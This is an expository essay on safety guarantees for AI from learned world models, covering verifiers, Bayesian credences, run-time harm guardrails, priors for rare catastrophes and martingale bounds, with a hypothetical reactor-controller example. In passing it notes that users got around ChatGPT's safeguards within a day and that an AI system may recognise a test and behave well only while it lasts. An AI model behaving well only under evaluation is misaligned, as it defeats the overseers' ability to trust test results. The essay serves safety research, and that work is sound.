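# Safety guarantees from a learned world model with approximate uncertainty

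## What a safety guarantee from a learned model requires

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a quantitative claim about how likely the system is to cause a specified harm, together with the assumptions under which the claim holds. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards, and engineers can write down much of the relevant physics by hand. But nobody can fully describe the surroundings of an AI system that runs a chemical plant or advises a hospital, so part of the description has to come from data. Researchers call such a description a world model, and use it to predict what will happen after a possible action in a given situation. A learned world model is one that a machine-learning system has fitted to observations.

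Learned models contain errors, and their users rarely know where. Users can estimate a model's uncertainty, but only approximately. The question is how much safety they can still guarantee.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

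Specifications differ from the reward functions that AI developers usually optimise because a system can satisfy a specification completely and then has nothing more to gain, whereas it can always gain more from an unbounded reward. How hard a specification is to write depends on the setting. "Keep the vessel below its rated pressure" can be written formally in one line, but "never give harmful advice" is hard to define formally because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life.

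The verifier's evidence can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker evidence, an estimate of this bound that converges to the right value as computing power grows. They rank verifiers from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10 (a proof short enough for people to check). In their view, strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where one knows after a finite computation how much remains uncovered. Many methods for estimating uncertainty in a large learned model offer only convergence in the long run, which places them at Level 6.

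### A proof about a model is only as good as the model

The verifier checks the controller only against a model of the world. ARIA, the British agency that funds much of this work, says on its *Funded projects* page that a certificate shows that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". If the model is wrong about the plant, the plant can still fail dangerously even though the proof is valid.

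For software, the gap between model and reality can be narrow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The proofs cover 239 entry points where automated testing tools normally feed the libraries unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The guarantee is still relative to a model, but engineers designed the processor to a written standard, and no such standard exists for the weather or a hospital's patients.

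The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this line of work through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. In November 2025 it dropped the programme's machine-learning strand. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. By late 2026 ARIA had also given up a planned call for applications that control physical processes. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million between them, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware.

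Cheaper proofs make the model more important. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, expects that as verification scales up, trust will come to rest on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit with care. A small calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much rests there. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

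(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that floor is 0.37. Keeping it at 0.99 over the same thousand steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula also requires a known ε, which nobody has for a learned model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. One reason they give is that a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse. The robot identifies a rarely used shortcut as a high-reward route, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive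 there. The model could be right about 99 per cent of logged trips and still make this mistake, because hardly any of those trips used the shortcut.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for guarantees of this kind. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. The second is that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably must operate in a world that permits accurate models. The third is that every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. The second reply seems the weakest, because an AI system may have an accurate model in a form that no verifier can use, and a plant controller can cause an accident without any elaborate plan. The first reply is stronger, but it works only if someone can identify the uncertainty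 and express it as a number that the verifier can use.

### Hypotheses, credences and Bayes' rule

Bayesian reasoning is the standard way to do this. The system keeps many candidate models of the world and assigns a probability to each, instead of fitting a single model.

A *hypothesis* (called a "theory" in some of the literature) is a complete probabilistic account of the environment that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and to harm, given what has happened so far and a proposed action. *Harm* is a yes-or-no event that the safety specification forbids. The *model class* is the set of all hypotheses the system can consider. The *true hypothesis* is the one that generates the data, whether or not it is in the model class.

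Before the data arrive, each hypothesis *h* has a *prior* probability P(*h*). The *likelihood* P(*D* | *h*) is the probability that *h* assigns to the data *D* that the system went on to observe. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior* probability:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) · P(*h*) / Σ P(*D* | *h′*) · P(*h′*)

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis *h′* in the model class and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is also called the system's *credence* in it. A hypothesis gains credence when it assigned the observed data a higher probability than its rivals did on average, and loses credence when it assigned a lower one.

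*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and informative data reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty*, as Wang and colleagues call it, is chance that would remain even if we knew the true hypothesis, as with the next roll of a die known to be fair. A single fitted model can represent chance perfectly well without representing any epistemic uncertainty, which is how a model can be confidently wrong about a shortcut that barely appears in its data.

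Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data. Guarantees that rest on the posterior therefore usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the model class contains the true hypothesis and the prior gives it a positive probability. This assumption is hard to check because Bayesian updating uses the data only to compare hypotheses already in the class.

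In practice, the sum in the denominator also has far too many terms to compute for any model class rich enough to describe a real plant. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and point to methods that approximate the posterior, including neural networks trained to sample hypotheses from it.

The last piece is a *guardrail*, a procedure that refuses an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* places this check at run time, so that the probability is estimated for each proposed action in its context. The agent that proposes the action can then be a system nobody understands, because the guarantee relies entirely on the harm estimate.

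### A plant controller with three hypotheses

In a hypothetical example, an AI controller runs a chemical reactor and considers raising the feed rate by five per cent for the next hour. More feed produces more heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Harm here means that the reactor's pressure exceeds its rated limit during that hour. The guardrail refuses any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold of 0.01.

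The controller's model class contains three hypotheses about the cooling system. Before the controller reads the plant's log of temperatures and pump vibrations, it gives each hypothesis a prior of one third.

| Hypothesis | State of the cooling system | Likelihood of the log | Credence | Probability of harm if the controller acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 0.0090 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| B | Pipes partly fouled, so heat leaves more slowly | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
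| C | Pump close to seizing, and likely to stop under extra load | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The credences follow from Bayes' rule. The numerator for hypothesis A is 0.0090 × 1/3 = 0.0030. The three numerators add up to 0.0100 × 1/3, or about 0.0033, and dividing 0.0030 by that sum gives A a credence of 0.90. A real log would have a much smaller likelihood under every hypothesis, but only the ratios matter. The vibration readings look much as they would with a healthy pump. A failing pump could also have produced them, with one ninetieth of the probability, so C has a credence of 0.01.

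The table shows both kinds of uncertainty. The credences express epistemic uncertainty, most of which a mechanic could remove by opening the pump. The figures in the last column express chance. Even if the mechanic found the pump close to seizing, it would still be a coin toss whether it failed during this hour.

### Which probability has to be small

Someone who calls the action safe might mean that harm is unlikely on average over the controller's credences. To check this, one weights each hypothesis's probability of harm by its credence and adds up the results:

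0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00518

This is the *posterior predictive probability* of harm. It is about half the threshold, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action. If the controller's credences are well calibrated, harm would follow in about 0.5 per cent of many unrelated decisions with the same figure, and a gambler who had to bet once on the outcome should use it. But the figure describes the controller's state of knowledge, not the probability of harm under any of the three hypotheses, so a different prior would give a different figure for the same pump.

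A safety claim about the plant itself means that harm is unlikely under the true hypothesis. If one of the three accounts is true, the probability of harm is 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.5. The first two values are well below the threshold, and the third is fifty times the threshold. The controller does not know which account is true, so it cannot determine which probability applies.

The third claim, which developers most often have evidence for, is that harm was rare in tests. Suppose engineers raised the feed rate a thousand times last year and the pressure never passed its limit. If those trials were independent and conditions in the next hour resemble last year's, the engineers can rule out a probability of harm above about 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence. The assumption of similar conditions is the weak point. If the pump was new last year and has since worn out, the trials provide almost no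 evidence about the risk now.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. Conditions may change if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. Even under fixed conditions, the inference is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

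The resemblance between test and use is especially doubtful for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Bengio calls such tests spot checks and adds that a system may recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts. Neither concludes that testing is useless, and in the Bayesian framework test results are data that enter through the likelihood. A clean trial on the present pump would be less probable under C than under A, so it would lower the credence in C. Last year's trials on the new pump would barely change the relative credence in A and C.

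A guarantee needs the claim about the true hypothesis, because people near the reactor face whatever probability of an explosion the pump's actual state produces, regardless of what the controller believed or how the tests went. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is true, a guardrail can at most compute an upper limit that covers the true one along with its plausible rivals. Bengio and co-authors compute theirs by searching for the most cautious hypothesis that the data still leave plausible. Any such limit depends on realizability, the assumption that the model class includes the true hypothesis. If the real danger is a blocked vent line, which A, B and C all leave out, then the model class is misspecified, and the controller can compute its credences correctly and still have no bound on the probability of an explosion.

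## Why an average over hypotheses can hide a rare catastrophe

The simplest guardrail compares a threshold with the posterior predictive probability of harm, which is the average of the probabilities of harm under each hypothesis, weighted by credence. For the reactor, that average is 0.00518, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail allows the action even though the pressure has a 50% chance of exceeding its limit under hypothesis C, the failing pump.

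C supplies about 97 per cent of the average, so the decision depends almost entirely on the credence in C. An engineer who distrusts the pump might start with a prior of one half for C and a quarter for each of the other two hypotheses. After reading the same log, the engineer would have a credence of 0.02 in C and an average of 0.0101, and the guardrail would block the action.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the average to a committee vote. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, but only one is correct, and nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which works as long as the majority agrees with the correct member about harm. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee can approve a dangerous action. In the seminar abstract *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*,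 Bengio warns that this could happen even with a perfectly computed posterior.

### The case for averaging

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, nevertheless supports using the average. It ranks actions by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If all that matters is whether the reactor exceeds its pressure limit and how much it produces, the hypotheses affect the ranking only through the posterior predictive probability. A known risk of 0.00518 and an average risk of 0.00518 over three hypotheses then lead to the same decision. The threshold reflects how bad harm is compared with the benefit of extra output. A threshold of 0.01 suits an operator for whom an explosion is about a hundred times as bad as the extra output is good.

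The average also gives the correct long-run rate of harm if the credences are right, whereas more cautious numbers can mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders in which Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to be ill, her parents needed the test's false-positive rate, but nobody had yet seen a false positive. A cautious upper limit on that rate implied a probability of illness of about 2 per cent, while the average over the paper's posterior implied about 5 per cent. The cautious limit gave the lower figure because a positive result is weaker evidence of illness when false positives are more common.

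This objection to caution is weaker for a guardrail that compares the probability of harm directly with a threshold, because a higher probability can only lead to a refusal. The objection applies again when refusing is also dangerous, as when a hospital withholds a treatment.

Averaging also has some experimental support. Bengio and co-authors simulated an agent that chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, learns from the rewards, and dies if a reward exceeds a fixed limit. A guardrail that used the posterior predictive probability prevented every death in 10,000 episodes when its threshold was low. At higher thresholds the agent died often, but averaging was not the only cause. Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, since 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each are fatal with probability 0.93. The simulation favours averaging because the researchers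 drew the true hypothesis from the same prior that the agent used, so the agent's credences were calibrated by construction. The designers of a plant controller cannot be sure that its credences are calibrated.

### From a low average to a bound

A low average does place some limit on the true probability of harm, through Markov's inequality. Write *q*(*h*) for the probability of harm under hypothesis *h*, and *m* for the average, which is the sum of P(*h* | *D*) · *q*(*h*) over every hypothesis in the model class. Now keep only the hypotheses with *q*(*h*) above some level *c*. Dropping the rest cannot increase the sum, because no term is negative, and every term that remains is at least *c* times the credence in its hypothesis:

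*m* ≥ Σ P(*h* | *D*) · *q*(*h*) ≥ *c* · P(*q* > *c* | *D*), summing over hypotheses with *q*(*h*) > *c*

Dividing by *c* gives

P(*q* > *c* | *D*) ≤ *m* / *c*

The credence that the true probability of harm exceeds *c* is therefore at most the posterior predictive probability divided by *c*. For the reactor and *c* = 0.4, the limit is 0.013, close to the controller's credence of 0.01 in C. For *c* = 0.01, the guardrail's threshold, the limit is 0.52. An action can pass on average even when the controller assigns a credence of about one half to the true risk being above the threshold.

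A stricter threshold fixes this. If the average is at most 0.0001, the credence that the true probability exceeds 0.01 is at most 1 per cent. But hypothesis A alone gives harm a probability of 0.0001, so the controller could raise the feed rate only if it were certain that the cooling system was sound. The inequality also applies only to the controller's credences, so if those come from a poor prior, the true risk may exceed *c* much more often than *m*/*c* implies.

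### When one error is final

The long-run argument for averaging depends on making many separate decisions. After an explosion, there may be no later decisions to balance it, and decisions are not always separate. Suppose a company runs a hundred reactors with pumps from the same batch, so that the same hypothesis is true of all of them. If the company raises the feed rate everywhere, the expected number of accidents is 0.52, but there would most likely be none if A or B is true and about fifty if C is true.

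A defender of expected utility can correctly answer that the company should assign fifty explosions an enormous negative utility and lower its threshold accordingly. But the decision then depends more on the credence in C, which is hard to know. Even if A and B carried no risk, a threshold of one in a million would require a credence in C below two in a million. The evidence in the log cannot establish that by itself, because it favours a sound pump over C by only ninety to one.

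*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) identifies a further difficulty with very small estimates. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model of the problem or the arithmetic may be wrong. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the estimate, the estimate is suspect. The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster. Hardly any argument is that reliable. So 10⁻⁴⁰ is not the probability to act on, though this does not make the disaster likely, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

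The same correction can reverse the reactor decision. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the three hypotheses miss the real danger, and that harm would then have a probability of 0.3. The corrected average is

0.98 × 0.00518 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0111

which is above the threshold. Both of the added figures are guesses, and they contribute more than half of the result.

### How little a clean record proves

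Testing could replace such guesses with evidence, but for rare events it does so very slowly. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, all of them come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives the usual upper limit by setting this probability to a small value such as 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

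For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no disastrous complication in a series of more than 30 patients. If the true risk were above 3/*n*, a record with no such events would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. This does not give a 95 per cent credence that the risk is lower, because that would require a prior.

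Certifying a risk below one in a million at this level takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of reactor operation, that is about 340 years. It takes longer if the reactor's true risk is not far below the limit, because some trials will then fail. The sample-size formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives about 7.7 million trials for a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted one in a million.

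A system can also pass every test by luck. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true probability of 0.005 has a 0.0067 probability of never occurring in a thousand trials. If a developer tested 150 systems with that failure probability for a thousand trials each, one would probably show no failures. Its observed failure rate would be zero, and so would the maximum-likelihood estimate, the failure probability that makes the data most probable. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier reliability engineering work that rejects this estimate as inadequate for risk-averse decisions. The shortage of observed failures also limits distribution-free testing, which uses no prior.

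### The prior settles what the trials leave open

A Bayesian can give a probability of harm on the next trial after any number of clean ones, but needs a prior over the harm rate *p*. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the probability of harm on the next trial after *n* clean ones is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 1,000 clean trials it is 1/1,002, or about 0.001. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the result as a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* describes the rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps the probability of an unseen event above zero.

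Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, examine a different prior, which Haldane proposed in 1932. Applied to safety, it gives half its weight to the hypothesis that harm is impossible and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates of harm. The probability of *n* clean trials is 1 if harm is impossible and 1/(*n* + 1) under the uniform half. After *n* clean trials, harm is therefore *n* + 1 times as likely to be impossible as possible, so the probability that it is possible is 1/(*n* + 2). If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial causes harm. The overall probability of harm on the next trial is the product, 1/(*n* + 2)², which is about 0.000001 after 1,000 clean trials.

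Given the same record, the two priors thus produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The ratio between the estimates is *n* + 2, so the disagreement grows with more clean trials. Laplace's prior gives a probability of about 50 per cent that at least one of the next thousand trials ends in harm, while Haldane's gives about 0.05 per cent.

The weight on "impossible" need not be one half. For a general weight *w*, Wagenmakers and co-authors correct a slip in Haldane's formula and obtain a probability of harm of (1 − *w*) / ((*n* + 2)(*nw* + 1)). After 1,000 clean trials this gives:

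| Prior weight on "harm is impossible" | Probability of harm in the next trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| 0.1 | 0.000009 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000001 |

Someone who gives a weight of only 1 per cent to harm being impossible already ends up with an estimated risk eleven times lower than Laplace's. Few people could say whether their own weight is 1 or 10 per cent, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.00001 would refuse the action at 1 per cent and allow it at 10 per cent.

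### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a prior probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods, and this advice is widely accepted. He named it *Cromwell's rule* after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

In the reactor example, if the designers had given hypothesis C a prior of zero, A and B would share all the credence. The average probability of harm could then never rise above 0.001, the probability that B assigns to harm. The guardrail would approve the action however violently the pump shook.

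A related principle, which philosophers call *regularity*, is that no coherent hypothesis should have a probability of zero. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can satisfy it. When infinitely many outcomes are equally likely, regularity requires infinitesimal probabilities, and *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that these change when one moves a set of outcomes without altering its shape. Abandoning regularity also causes problems. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, argues that the standard rules for updating credences break down when an event of probability zero occurs, and that the known repairs help only temporarily. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects that only an ideally rational and logically omniscient agent could follow regularity. This objection seems the most relevant to a learned world model, because a finite computer cannot represent every coherent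 hypothesis, and its model class assigns a probability of zero to everything it omits.

Cromwell's rule also sets no minimum above zero for a prior. A prior of one in a billion for C satisfies the rule, but after the controller has read the log, C would add only about one part in a hundred billion to the average.

### Choosing a prior for an unprecedented event

Uniform priors are not neutral. Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, gives harm a probability of one half before any trial has taken place. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war that year. If each trial were a day instead of a year, the rule would have given the same chance of war on the first day.

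Harold Jeffreys, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, had the opposite complaint, that a uniform prior leaves too little confidence in a law after many trials. Such a prior gives any exact law, including "harm never happens", a probability of zero, and no number of confirming cases can change that. Jeffreys wrote that the resulting low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later built a system of inductive logic with the same feature, and in the 1960s and 1970s Jaakko Hintikka and others modified it so that a general law keeps some probability until an exception appears. This helps scientists confirm laws, but in a safety assessment it lowers the estimated probability of harm and can make a system look safer than it is. The assessor should therefore have evidence for the probability assigned to "harm never happens", such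 as a physical reason why the harm cannot occur.

Less absolute background knowledge can also supply a prior. Winkler and co-authors consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. It caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the reaction rate. Priors that statisticians call noninformative give 95 per cent limits anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent, so calling them objective does not determine which one to use. The old agent, however, caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A prior centred on that rate, with a 95 per cent chance that the new rate is less than five times as high, lowers the limit to 0.11 per cent.

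*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes something similar for events that have not yet been observed. It replaces 1/(*N* + 2) with 1/(*N* + *M* + 2), where *N* is the number of periods without the event and *M* is chosen from the frequency of comparable events. If we set *M* to 100,000 based on records of similar pumps, a thousand hours without the event on this pump would hardly change the estimate of about 0.00001. The estimate's accuracy would therefore depend on how closely those pumps resemble this one.

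Some events have no obvious comparison. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, contrasts an asteroid impact with a catastrophe caused by AI. Astronomers agree on how asteroids move, so ordinary observations bring their estimates together. People who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about the mechanism itself, and if their accounts predict the same events up to now, another uneventful year does not change their relative credences. A commenter replied that the everyday world contains enough evidence about algorithms and economics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior. The essay's defence was that such evidence helps only where the rival accounts predict different observations. Both sides could accept the reactor as an illustration. An hour without failure may hardly distinguish a sound pump from one that fails only under extra load,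 but a mechanic who opens the pump can tell them apart in an afternoon. It remains unclear how often such an inspection is possible for the risks that matter most.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers must often work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing also carries risks. It also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block any action by describing a terrible enough outcome. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply addresses the present dispute about AI, but a guardrail with a very low threshold would still need some way to exclude far-fetched hypotheses.

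Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed a compromise called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, for example that there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk of catastrophe from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001. The assessor then uses the worst prior consistent with those statements. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) adopts this method because well-designed robots produce almost no data on catastrophic failure, which makes any particular family of priors questionable.

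Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much more evidence this caution requires. Suppose an assessor wants 99 per cent confidence that a protection system will handle its next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate (up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand), the worst prior that matches them requires 46,861 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad add that no single prior is the worst for every claim, and that extremely high reliability often can't be shown unless the assessor can justify strong prior beliefs.

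The problem is worse when tests are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long run of tests without failures can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, because it also suggests that the tests are repeating one another. The effect disappears if the assessor has some prior confidence that the software has no faults. In the paper's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, that prior confidence is 70 per cent. Bengio and co-authors apply similar caution to hypotheses instead of priors.

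## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues judge an action by the plausible hypothesis that assigns it the highest probability of harm, not by what most of the hypotheses predict. If the correct hypothesis is among them, its probability of harm cannot exceed this maximum. So if the maximum is below the threshold, the action is safe enough whichever of them is correct.

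A model class rich enough to describe a chemical plant also contains hypotheses under which switching on a lamp causes an explosion, so the maximum probability of harm over the whole class is close to 1 for every action. Bengio and co-authors therefore take the maximum only over hypotheses that the data leave plausible. However, a run of misleading data could make the true hypothesis look implausible and so exclude it. The mathematics they presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence all assumes realizability, and most of it goes into showing that this exclusion is unlikely.

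### When observations are independent

The easier case is i.i.d. data, meaning observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, like temperature readings from a plant whose condition and operation never change. Proposition 3.1 of the paper assumes that the model class is countable, so its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the Bayesian credence in the true hypothesis tends to 1 with probability 1, so from some point on the true hypothesis always has the highest credence.

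Each observation multiplies the ratio of the true hypothesis's credence to a rival's by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. This adds to the logarithm of the credence ratio, and the average amount added per observation is the *KL divergence* between the truth and the rival. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so the credence ratio grows without limit. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per observation, the ratio grows by a factor of 100 after about 460 observations.

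This argument covers one rival at a time, and an infinite class may always contain others that have not yet fallen behind. To cover them all at once, Bengio and co-authors use a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Doob assumed that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, and showed that the posterior then converges to it with probability 1. Any exceptions must therefore have a total prior of zero, so in a countable class no hypothesis with a positive prior can be an exception. But if the class contains a hypothesis for every failure rate between 0 and 1, each rate can have a prior of zero, and the true one might be an exception. The posterior can still converge to the true rate in such a class, but proving this requires further conditions.

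The bound on harm follows in two lines. As before, *q*(*h*) is the probability of harm under hypothesis *h*. Let *h*\* be the true hypothesis, and let *h*′ be the hypothesis with the largest product of credence and harm. Because *h*′ has the largest product,

P(*h*′ | *D*) · *q*(*h*′) ≥ P(*h*\* | *D*) · *q*(*h*\*)

Once the true hypothesis has the highest credence, replacing P(*h*′ | *D*) with P(*h*\* | *D*) cannot make the left side smaller. Dividing both sides by P(*h*\* | *D*) then gives Proposition 3.3:

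*q*(*h*\*) ≤ *q*(*h*′)

For the reactor, the products are 0.00009 for the sound cooling system (A), 0.00009 for the fouled pipes (B) and 0.005 for the failing pump (C). C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the increase in feed rate.

The proof works only if the true hypothesis already ranks first, and the proposition does not give the number of observations this takes. That number depends on the true hypothesis, its rivals and luck. Suppose a misleading log had reduced the credence in C to 0.0001 and left B with 0.0999. B would then have the largest product, and the bound would be 0.001. If the pump were about to seize, the true probability of harm would be five hundred times the bound. More data would eventually correct the mistake, but the operator could not tell from the credences that it was necessary to wait. A controller's data are also rarely independent,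 since pumps wear out and the controller's own actions affect what it observes next.

### The inverse credence of the truth

When observations are not independent, a hypothesis has to give a probability for each observation given all earlier ones. Two hypotheses can then make different predictions early on and identical ones from then on, so the credence in the true hypothesis need not approach 1. Bengio and co-authors prove a weaker result: this credence is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value.

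The proof follows the inverse of the credence. Let *D*ₜ be the data after *t* observations, and define

*W*ₜ = 1 / P(*h*\* | *D*ₜ)

A large *W* means the system gives the true hypothesis a probability close to zero. If that hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, *W* starts at 10.

Let *p*(*z*) be the probability that the true hypothesis assigns to a possible next observation *z*. Let *a*(*z*) be the average of the probabilities that all hypotheses assign to it, weighted by credence. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in the truth by *p*(*z*)/*a*(*z*), so it multiplies the inverse by *a*(*z*)/*p*(*z*):

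*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ · *a*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)

The next observation comes from the true environment, so each possible *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*). The expected value of the next *W*, given the data so far, is therefore

Σ *p*(*z*) · *W*ₜ · *a*(*z*) / *p*(*z*) = *W*ₜ · Σ *a*(*z*) ≤ *W*ₜ

The factor *p*(*z*) cancels, leaving the sum of *a*(*z*) over the observations that are possible under the truth. Since *a* is an average of probability distributions, it adds up to 1 over all observations, so this sum is at most 1. It is below 1 only if some observation that is impossible under the truth has positive probability under some rival.

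*W* is therefore a *supermartingale*, meaning that its expected next value is no higher than its present value, whatever has happened so far. The proof makes no assumption about how observations depend on one another, so it also covers a plant that ages.

Suppose that the true hypothesis has a credence of 0.1 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to an alarm in the next hour, while every other hypothesis assigns 0.1. The average probability of an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the alarm sounds, the credence rises to 0.36 and *W* falls from 10 to 2.8. If it doesn't, the credence falls to 0.058 and *W* rises to 17.2. Under the true hypothesis the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of *W* after the hour is (2.8 + 17.2) / 2 = 10, the same as before.

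### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a process that does not rise on average, though it can still rise by chance. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville showed that if a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this result as the counterpart of Markov's inequality for a whole sequence.

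Bengio and co-authors explain it with a share price. If *W* were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit from holding it. Suppose the price had more than a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. An investor could then buy at the start, sell as soon as the price got there, and expect to make a profit on average, which is impossible if *W* is a supermartingale.

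Setting *k* to 1/δ, we find that *W* stays below 1/δ times its starting value for ever with probability at least 1 − δ. In terms of credence, this is Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(*h*\* | *D*ₜ) ≥ δ · P(*h*\*) for every *t*

With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the credence in the truth never falls below 0.005.

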